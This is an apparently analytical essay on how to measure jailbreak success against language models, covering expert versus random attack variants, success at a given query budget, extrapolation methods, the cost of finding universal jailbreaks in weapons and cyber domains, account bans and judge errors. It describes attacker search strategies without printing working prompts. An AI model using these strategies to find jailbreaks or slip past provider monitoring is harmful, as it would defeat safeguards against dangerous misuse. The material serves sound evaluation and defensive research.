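An exam average is a fair measure of how a student will do on similar questions that someone picks without regard to the student's weaknesses. But an attacker is more like an examiner who has found out which questions the student gets wrong and sets only those.

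The premise alone also doesn't rule out averaging, because an average over different attacks is still useful when its weights reflect how often each attack is used in practice. The case against an unweighted average depends mostly on how attackers choose among variants.

### Attackers have reasons to prefer some variants

The most direct evidence comes from the tests behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared an expert's variants with random combinations of the same 67 building blocks, which they had collected mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. The other 44 are optional: 21 additions to the prompt, 17 ways of transforming its content and six follow-up messages.

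A variant combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. Each addition can be present or absent, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Timm and colleagues count more than 10⁸ valid variants.

They drew 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer then composed another 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies, but chose the other parts based on experience of what tends to work.

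The 360 requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues screened the variants in stages to avoid running every variant on every request. In each domain, a variant had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it passed the final stage in at least one domain.

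| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one. Repeating the plain requests can't explain these results. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any attack, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one.

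The red-teamer's preferences were well founded. Timm and colleagues used the random pool to measure how much each building block raised or lowered the success rate. The five blocks that the red-teamer favoured most relative to random selection all raised it, while five that the red-teamer left out lowered it or made almost no difference. A researcher deciding whether to add 1 or 1.1 to a variable before taking its logarithm has no comparable knowledge.

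A beginner facing 10⁸ possible variants may have little reason to start with one rather than another. Their choice would then be close to arbitrary, and 6.3% may be a better guide than 77%. The expert pool reflects only one person's skill, and another red-teamer might have done better or worse.

The pool probably understates what this red-teamer could do, though, because they used weak core strategies as often as strong ones and did not tailor the variants to any particular model or domain. Beginners can also borrow from experts. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because providers patch them, but they found that the underlying methods still work after some adaptation.

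Many of the variants share the building blocks that the red-teamer favoured, so the 385 successes represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. This overlap matters to a developer who wants to know how much there is to fix, but it matters less to an attacker, who needs only one variant that works.

### Attackers can see the results and leave the list

Preregistration can commit a researcher to a set of specifications, or an evaluator to a set of variants, but it does not limit the attacker. An attacker sees the chatbot's reply to each variant at once and can then keep the variant, change part of it or drop it.

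Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its responses. Every variant in their two pools is fixed in advance, including the follow-up messages. They explain that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving, but would cost too much to run over so many variants and requests. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to attackers who prepare a prompt and never revise it. Researchers have repeatedly adapted their attacks to break defences that had passed a fixed set of tests.

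This weakens one of the main attractions of a specification curve. Rohrer and colleagues explain that some readers find a uniform curve reassuring because the results are similar whichever decision one considers correct. That holds only if the correct decision is in the set. Specialists can at least try to list the defensible ways of analysing 92 hurricanes. But a curve showing zero success for every attack variant reassures a developer only about attackers who use the variants tested.

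Neither the set of specifications nor the set of jailbreak variants is ever complete, but the test for adding to each is different. Next year somebody may propose a control variable that nobody has considered, and the hurricane curve would have to change, but only if the proposer can defend the new specification to other researchers. An attacker only has to run a new variant and see that it works.

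Evaluators still need fixed sets of variants to compare models, but the results don't put a limit on what an attacker can do.

### What zero successes in 1,000 draws can rule out

Random sampling seems to offer a way around this, at least for variants that use known building blocks, because a random sample supports conclusions about the variants that nobody drew. The conclusions are about what share of them work. If a share p of all variants are universal jailbreaks, the probability that 1,000 independent draws contain none is

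(1 − p)^1000

If a share p of variants are universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this limit. After n draws without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 0.3% of variants being universal, which would be about 300,000 out of 10⁸.

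The true number may be far lower, even zero. Timm and colleagues apply the same rule when they estimate the least an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. If 300,000 variants worked, they would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the mean ASR over all 10⁸, a negligible amount, but they would still give an attacker many variants to choose from.

Larger samples lower the limit slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 of the 10⁸ variants work, an evaluator would need about 300,000 draws without a success. If 1,000 variants worked, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

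The figure of 300,000 also assumes that every variant was equally likely to be drawn. Timm and colleagues spread their draws evenly over the core strategies, but these may not all have the same number of valid combinations. The 0.3% is therefore strictly a limit on the success rate under their sampling plan. Each core strategy got only about 43 draws, and 43 failures for any one strategy are compatible with about 7% of its variants being universal.

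The rule of three doesn't apply to the expert's 500 variants, which are not a random sample. They may still be the better evidence about skilled attackers, because an experienced person would try variants like these early. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been only slightly harder to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of the 500 should have worked.

Even so, neither pool revealed everything. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak has got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. AI Frontiers calls a jailbreak universal if it works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests, which may be a looser standard than FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The case fits FAR.AI's warning in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result for the two strongest models is not a certificate of safety.

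### The attacker's preference for success is part of the threat

A researcher looking for a publishable result and an attacker looking for a harmful answer can both try one option after another and keep the one that gives them what they want. But reporting one of the 37 significant hurricane specifications because it is significant doesn't change how many people died in hurricanes, so a reader who corrects for the researcher's preference gets closer to the truth. An attacker who picks the variant with an ASR of 81% gets harmful answers to about four fifths of the requests, and correcting for that preference would remove real harm from the estimate.

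The closest parallel in social science is a multiverse analysis run by a critic. The critic wants to know whether the researchers could have reached a misleading result, just as an evaluator wants to know whether an attacker could find a successful attack, and the median result doesn't answer either question.

However, ASRs are reported by researchers, not attackers, and many researchers would like a high number. If they report the variant that did best by luck, their preference biases the result, as it would in any other study. Averaging removes the luck but also the real differences between variants, so retesting on new requests is still the better remedy.

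FAR.AI's procedure partly does this. The second stage used new requests, but the final 72 included requests from the earlier stages. A variant with a true ASR of 65% would reach the threshold of 54 successes in 72 about one time in 20, so a few of the jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues counted may be slightly less reliable than labeled. Errors in the other direction are also likely, because their automated judge missed some real successes.

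Attackers may also want something other than the highest ASR. A person who needs help with a single task cares about that one request, and may choose a variant with a lower ASR because it needs few resources, is hard to detect or is likely to give an accurate answer. This is a good reason to rank variants by what attackers want, but not to average over all of them.

### How far the average falls short

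The effect of the attacker's choice can be written as one term. Let w(v) be the probability that an attacker uses variant v, out of n tested variants. If the attacker uses one variant per request, then

attacker's success rate = mean ASR + n × Cov(w, ASR)

Here the mean is the plain average, and Cov is the covariance across the n variants between the probability of using a variant and its ASR. The covariance is zero if the attacker's choices are unrelated to success, and positive if the attacker tends to use the variants that work. In the invented example, attackers who used variant A 80% of the time had a success rate of 52%. The plain average accounts for 33 points of that, and favoring variants that work accounts for the other 19.

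When a researcher picks specifications by their results, the same term measures selective reporting, and a good summary should leave it out, as the plain average does. For an attacker, the term measures knowledge and skill, so the plain average is wrong to omit it.

An attacker who chooses a variant at least as well as chance can therefore expect at least the mean ASR. An attacker who settles on a single variant from the tested set can't exceed the best ASR, but one who tries several variants on each request, or makes up new ones, can.

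Maple and colleagues argue that defenders need to know how typical the best result is among the variants tested. This is doubtful when attackers can choose their variant, because the one that succeeds on 81% of requests is just as dangerous whether or not the evaluator also ran 35 worse ones. If attackers have to search for that variant, the useful quantity is how long the search takes, which the average alone doesn't determine.

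### What the average can still rank

An average can misstate the danger and still rank models, or the risks within a model, correctly. Timm and colleagues found good evidence of this when they compared the average ASR of the random variants with that of the expert variants for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains. Across these ten pairs of model and domain, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find a different kind of weakness.

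A developer with only the random results would have known which domains to work on first. Random variants are also easy to produce and don't require an expert, so they suit routine testing.

The evidence covers only the two models that broke, so it can't show whether an average would correctly rank two models that both resist nearly everything. That comparison matters most as safeguards improve. Some agreement was also likely because both pools used the same building blocks and the same spread of core strategies. Attacks that adapt to the target might produce a different order.

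Average ASR can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 variants against two models. On the first, every variant has an ASR of 10%. On the second, 99 variants always fail and one has an ASR of 90%. The means are 10% and 0.9%, so the second model looks about 11 times safer, but an attacker who knows which variant works succeeds against it nine times as often as against the first.

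Averages should rank models well when many variants can exploit the models' weaknesses, as seems true of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averages are less reliable for a model whose developer has blocked the common variants but missed an uncommon one. The jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that such gaps can exist even in a model that resisted all 1,500 variants in a test.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests in July, and other leaderboards also rank these by averages. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, the same order as for chemical weapons. Its test attacks come from public competitions that have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Because people designed these attacks to succeed, their average success rate is a better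 guide to a motivated attacker than an average over random combinations. The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1 is a less direct guide, since it combines resistance to common adversarial techniques with four public evaluations and also rewards models for answering harmless requests.

### Attackers who get tired

The argument does not require attackers who know everything and never stop, and real attackers are not like that. In Gray Swan's November competition, most participants broke no models, even with prizes on offer, while the minority who succeeded averaged about 133 breaks each. The best known attack would have poorly predicted what most participants could do, and the overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt was probably too low for the successful minority.

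Time also limits people. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that jailbreaking some models went from taking ten minutes to taking seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Many people would give up well before that, and FAR.AI points out that repeated attempts may also alert a provider's security staff.

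But attackers who give up on one model can move to another, so their choice of model raises the same problem as their choice of variant. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest available frontier models. A random variant was universal 2% of the time on average across the four models FAR.AI tested, but that average matters little to an attacker who can go straight to Grok 4.5.

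Real attackers have limited skill and time, which is also a problem for evaluators who want to replace the average with the worst case. Davies reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every system they tested. If the worst case allows unlimited skill and time, all of those systems get the same score, whether they took ten minutes or seven hours to jailbreak.

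## Attack success as a function of the attacker's budget

An attacker who has one call to the target model and picks a variant at random succeeds at the mean ASR. With unlimited calls, the same attacker would eventually succeed on every request for which at least one variant works. Real attackers are somewhere in between, so evaluators can report ASR at budget B, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B calls.

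### Drawing variants at random

Suppose an attacker draws a variant at random for every call and moves on to the next request after a success. Let q(r) be the average success rate of the variants on request r. If the calls are independent, then

ASR at budget B = average over r of 1 − (1 − q(r))^B

When B = 1, this is the mean ASR. For larger budgets, it also depends on how much the requests differ, as it does when an attacker repeats a single prompt. The mean ASR is 5% in all the invented examples below.

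| Success rate per call | 1 call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% on five requests in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given mean ASR, ASR at budget B is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable, so it cannot exceed 1 − (1 − mean ASR)^B.

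The encoding attack on Llama-3.1-8B was well below this limit. Its mean ASR was 2.7%, so 36 random draws would succeed on about 63% of requests if all were equally vulnerable. The 36 variants together succeeded on only 43%, even though running each variant once should do at least as well on average as drawing 36 at random. Some requests must therefore have been much harder than others.

### Reusing what works

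An attacker who keeps drawing variants at random ignores what they learned from earlier calls. Two hypothetical attack families have 20 variants each. In family A, every variant succeeds 5% of the time on any request. In family B, one variant always works and the other 19 never do.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 5% | 5% |
| ASR after 20 random calls per request | 64% | 64% |
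| Calls for 100 requests, drawing at random | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Calls for 100 requests, reusing what worked | 2,000 | About 120 |

In family A, the variant that happened to succeed is no better than the others, so reusing it saves no calls. In family B, the first success identifies the variant that always works. Finding it takes 20 calls on average, and the other 99 requests then take one call each.

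More generally, suppose a share f of the variants succeed with probability s per call and the rest never do. The average number of calls needed for N requests is

- N / (f × s) for an attacker who draws at random
- 1 / (f × s) + (N − 1) / s for an attacker who reuses the first variant that works

The two are equal when N = 1, so someone who needs a single answer gains nothing from this kind of learning. For anyone with many requests, the mean ASR is not enough, because it gives only the product f × s. The best ASR gives s but not f. If only one variant in 2,000 worked, the best ASR would still be 100%, but the search would take 2,000 calls on average.

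ASR at budget B also does not capture this kind of learning, because it gives every request its own budget. If an attacker instead has 200 calls in total for 100 requests, random draws produce about ten successes in either family, while reusing what works almost always produces all 100 in family B.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 published attacks under shared budgets of up to 100 calls per request. They counted every response from the target model as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and practice runs. An attack could use earlier responses to write its next prompt, so the comparison was not limited to random draws. The three attacks with fixed templates ran each template once and then stopped.

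They also set the target models to choose the most likely word every time. The same prompt should then get nearly the same response, so extra calls helped mainly through new prompts rather than through the plain repetition that complicated the earlier comparisons of best ASR and union.

On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through a tree of prompts had an ASR of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes to the text. After 100 calls, the random-change attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. That gap is only nine requests, but averages over five models on a different request set show the same reversal. The tree search led by 36.4% to 27.2% after five calls, the two were tied at 59.6% after 30, and the random-change attack led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100.

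The rewriting attack from the May proposal changed rank even more, from last of eight attacks after one call to third after five and sixth after 100. But one attack ranked first at every budget, with a success rate of 40.4% after one call and 99.4% after 100, so the choice of budget doesn't affect every comparison.

He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times to see how much the curves depended on the particular requests used. The general shapes were stable, but some attacks' confidence intervals overlapped at individual budgets. They therefore advise against giving much weight to small differences at a single budget.

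Most of the models in this comparison are old. In a separate test with 20 calls per request and a different judge, the attack that had led at every budget had an average success rate of 35.3% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tree search averaged 35.0% and the random changes 7.0%. The random changes might catch up again with more calls, but 20 calls are too few to tell.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

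Measuring ASR at a budget of 1,000 for 159 requests takes up to 159,000 responses. A method that needs fewer responses is to make 100 tries per request, estimate each request's success rate and put the estimates into the formula for ASR at budget B. This underestimates ASR because any request with no successes gets an estimated success rate of zero. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

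Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling how success rates vary across requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, this gives

ASR at budget N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

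where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They mostly use a version that starts from the measured ASR at a smaller budget n:

ASR at budget N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at budget n) × (n / N)^α

If an attack has an ASR of 60% after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 80%, and for 10,000 it is 90%. Every tenfold increase in the budget halves the share of requests that hold out. A smaller α means that more requests have success rates near zero, so ASR grows more slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

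Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, with 10,000 runs per request to establish the true values. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. It could also predict how many tries an attack would need to reach an ASR of 95%. In the three cases they present, predictions from 200 tries per request were off by 4% to 19%.

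The fitted parameters help explain why the ranking of attacks changes with the budget. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes random changes to the text and one that uses a specially trained model to write part of the prompt. The fitted distributions imply that a single try succeeds about 15% of the time with random changes and about 27% with the trained model. But α was 0.37 for the random changes and only 0.16 for the trained model, which had many more requests with a success rate near zero per try. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

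*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a more general result about repeated attempts at a set of problems. The negative logarithm of the overall success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts only if enough problems have success rates near zero, distributed in a particular way. Attack success at large budgets therefore depends mostly on requests whose success rates are so low that a small test can barely measure them.

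This is also where the Beta assumption is hardest to check. It passed statistical tests in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the others had too many requests that almost always failed or almost always succeeded. A Beta distribution also gives no request a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as the budget grows. If a model is immune to some requests, the formula will overestimate ASR at a large enough budget.

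So far, however, nine of the 12 predictions have been too low and two too high. The largest error was about six points. An evaluator using SABER to decide whether a model is safe enough should allow for underestimates, especially when extrapolating further than the main test's factor of ten.

### Measuring and forecasting rare failures

Success rates near zero matter even when nobody uses a jailbreak, because repeated sampling can produce harmful answers that are rare in a single response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test with 313 plain harmful requests and 10,000 responses to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely word, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than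 Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

Judge errors also add up over this many samples. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless responses, it would have flagged about 63% of safe requests. It must therefore have been more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, though perhaps not on the other models.

The study also tested importance sampling as a way to estimate these rates. The researchers altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a success. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method avoids extrapolation, but outsiders can't use it on a closed model because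 it requires access to the model's internal activity and output probabilities.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the success rate of the best prompt among many. They used a language model to write 100,000 different prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. These prompts are much like random variants of a single request, so the researchers were in effect predicting the success rate of the best variant in a larger sample than the evaluator has tested.

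They took logarithms, fitted a line to the ten most successful prompts in a small test, and extended it to forecast results for larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the best prompt in 10 succeeds once in 10^8 tries, the best in 100 once in 10^4, and the best in 1,000 once in 10^2. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast for the best prompt in 10,000 is one success in ten tries.

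When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to compare two similar models. In most experiments, they measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword rather than of a useful answer.

Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt and that test prompts come from the same distribution as those in actual use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model. They describe these probabilities as reference measures, not as estimates of how often the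 behaviour occurs in deployment. A forecast of jailbreak success has the same limitation, since an attacker who changes methods is drawing from another distribution.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

An attacker with many requests benefits from looking for one variant that works on most of them, like the good variant in family B. In FAR.AI's random search, about one variant in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of each universal jailbreak found at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They divided the total spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks, which implies that the searches cost about $3,700 and $5,000 in total, respectively.

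An average over dozens of finds is not quite what an attacker would pay for one. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests random variants until one proves reliable. The attacker first tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Any variant that passes gets up to 103 tries in total, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is the product of four quantities:

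- the price of one try
- the average number of tries per variant, including those dropped early
- the number of variants the attacker has to test before one passes
- a correction for successful variants that are nearly the same

For example, if 10% of variants pass the initial screen, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 tries per variant instead of 103. The table compares the expected number of tries with and without the screen.

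| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

With the same models and variants, an attacker who fully tests every variant would spend roughly 5 to 11 times as much. An estimate of the required budget therefore depends on how sensibly the attacker searches as well as on how many variants work.

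The correction for similar variants is debatable. If an attacker draws at random from a fixed pool, the expected number of draws depends only on how many variants work, not on how similar they are. Timm and colleagues, however, reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

Timm and colleagues also varied their assumptions. With initial screens of between 0 and 30 requests, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were always the most expensive. Oddly, the estimated cost falls when a jailbreak has to work on a larger share of requests, partly because the attacker needs fewer tries to confirm a very high success rate. A more reliable jailbreak should not be cheaper to find, so the estimates are better for ranking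 models than for putting a price on a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to set a lower limit of $14,200 on the expected cost for the two models with no universal jailbreaks, and for all four models in biology. A lucky attacker could pay less. If the expected cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success after spending $1,500. The limit applies only to random search with FAR.AI's variants and tools. An attacker without those tools would have to build or buy them, and a skilled attacker might need far fewer tries.

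### Calls, money or computation

The ranking of attacks can depend on how evaluators measure the budget. He and colleagues measured it in calls to the target model because every prompt-based attack must make them and anyone can count them. But counting calls leaves out the length of each response, its price and the work of designing a template.

Counting only calls to the target also leaves out calls to any other models the attacker uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack that led at every budget reached an ASR of 60% with one call to the target per request, but it averaged 17.5 calls to the model that writes its prompts. The rewriting attack needed 13 calls to the target and 7.1 to the other model. The first attack is better for someone worried about detection, while the second may be cheaper for someone who pays more for the prompt writer than for the target. For this reason, He and colleagues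 report the two kinds of call separately.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to measure the budget in computation. They add up the arithmetic operations of the target, the judge and any model that writes prompts, then plot ASR against the total. After ten steps against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, an attack that uses the model's gradients had an ASR of 67% and a rewriting attack had 75%. To reach 50%, the gradient attack needed about four times as much computation as the rewriting attack, and most of this difference would not have shown up in a count of steps.

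However, the computation needed to break a model can rise without the model becoming any better at refusing. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with templates took 2.8 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5-billion version. The larger model uses about 14 times as much computation to produce a response of the same length, so its size alone could account for the increase. For closed models, outsiders can only guess at the computation used, and attackers pay by the token.

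Stored prompts are another problem. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that takes no computation, because someone else did the work earlier. The paper treats this as a limited concern, since developers are likely to block ready-made prompts in newer models. Until they do, an attacker can copy a working prompt with very little effort. An evaluator could report the effort of finding a variant separately from the effort of using it, as in the two terms of the formula for an attacker who reuses what works.

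### Account bans

Providers of closed models limit how many calls a customer can make, and may suspend accounts that send harmful requests. If each failed call carries a probability d of a ban, an attacker working on a request with success rate q succeeds before being banned with probability

q / [q + (1 − q) × d]

When d is 5%, this is about 51% for a request with a success rate of 5%, but only 9% for one with a success rate of 0.5%. Without bans, both would approach 100% with enough calls. So if the provider notices failed attempts, the results for 1,000 or 10,000 tries overstate the danger from an attacker with a single account.

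Bans also make the difference between families A and B more important. To get answers to 100 requests, an attacker who reuses what works makes about 1,900 failed calls in family A and about 19 in family B. At the same 5% risk of a ban per failure, that leads to about 95 bans in family A and one in family B. A provider that monitors accounts might easily stop the attacker using family A and hardly notice the one using family B, although the mean ASR is 5% for both.

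The calculation assumes that only failures attract attention, but a provider may also detect successful attacks afterwards. An attacker can open new accounts or spread the calls over several, so a ban may raise the cost of an attack without stopping it. Bans don't protect open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own hardware doesn't need an account.

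## Specification curves for the evaluator's own choices

Specification curve analysis is meant for situations like the one an evaluator faces when measuring an attack's success. The evaluator has to choose a judge, a threshold for success, a set of requests, the target model's sampling settings and how many times an attack must succeed before it counts. Each of these choices usually has several defensible options, and in most threat models the attacker doesn't control them. The evaluator often has an interest in the result too, since someone proposing a new attack would like a high ASR and the developer of a model would like a low one.

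### How far the choices move the result

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested twelve wordings of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge applied each version to the same responses, which six models had given to HarmBench's 400 requests without any attack. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all twelve, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes swapped places in the ranking.

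Most of this variation came from requests about copyright, where the harmful share moved by 39.6 percentage points. It moved by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it probably accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the overall rate. The wording of the instructions affects the results less when an evaluator tests only requests about weapons.

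Changing the judge itself can matter more. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports 12 million responses from a small Qwen model, of which one judge marked 4.4% as harmful and a second marked 0.3%. Both judges marked only 0.12% as harmful, so the first had not marked more than half of the responses that the second did. The second judge was therefore not just applying a higher threshold for harm.

Newer judges also disagree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models judged the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three labeled between 58% and 66%. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if four of the five judges agree, and it keeps every verdict so that others can apply a different rule.

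Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between them varied by attack and model, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. A constant gap would not change how attacks or models rank, but a varying gap could lead two laboratories to rank the same attacks differently because they used different judges.

The request set can distort results in a more basic way. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison include one for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories of that set, models complied with 80% to 94% of the plain requests. Requests like these don't belong on a specification curve, because no reasonable evaluator would count the answers as harmful.

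### Judge errors and how to correct them

Judges make two kinds of error, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how both affect the measured ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For an attack with one response per request,

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

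In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the expected ASR based on the judge's labels is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge misses more of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of the second's harmless ones. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

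Error rates do differ between models. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports how often a judge agreed with human checks on twelve models. Agreement fell steeply as the models' ASR rose (a correlation of −0.96) and was lowest for a tiny Qwen model that gave incoherent replies 31% of the time. The check covered only about 80 replies per model, so small differences in agreement mean little.

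If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge caught 76.4% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. A measured ASR of 75%, their threshold for a universal jailbreak, therefore implies a true rate of (75 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or about 98%. The correction varies by domain because the error rates do.

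| Domain | False positives | Missed jailbreaks | Expected ASR of an attack that always works | True rate implied by a measured 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% | 67% | Above 100% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 81% | 92% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% | 89% | 85% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 73% | Above 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 77% | 97% |
| All | 2.3% | 23.6% | 76% | 98% |

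A true rate above 100% is impossible, so the judge must miss fewer jailbreaks for some variants than it did in the labelled sample. The table still suggests that the 75% threshold is much harder to reach in some domains than in others. With these error rates, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would be expected to score 67% and fail the test. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, even for the two models that broke in every other domain. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert variants produced ten universal jailbreaks there against the older Grok 4.3. The biological miss rate is also uncertain, since it comes from only 60 real jailbreaks.

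The 98% figure is uncertain for another reason. Timm and colleagues chose most of the 600 responses based on the judge's verdict, taking roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that part of the sample, about 3% of the flagged responses were false alarms and 28% of the unflagged ones were missed jailbreaks. If those shares also held for a variant with a measured ASR of 75%, its true rate would be 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.28, or about 80%. Both calculations indicate that the judge undercounts jailbreaks, but they differ considerably on the size of the undercount.

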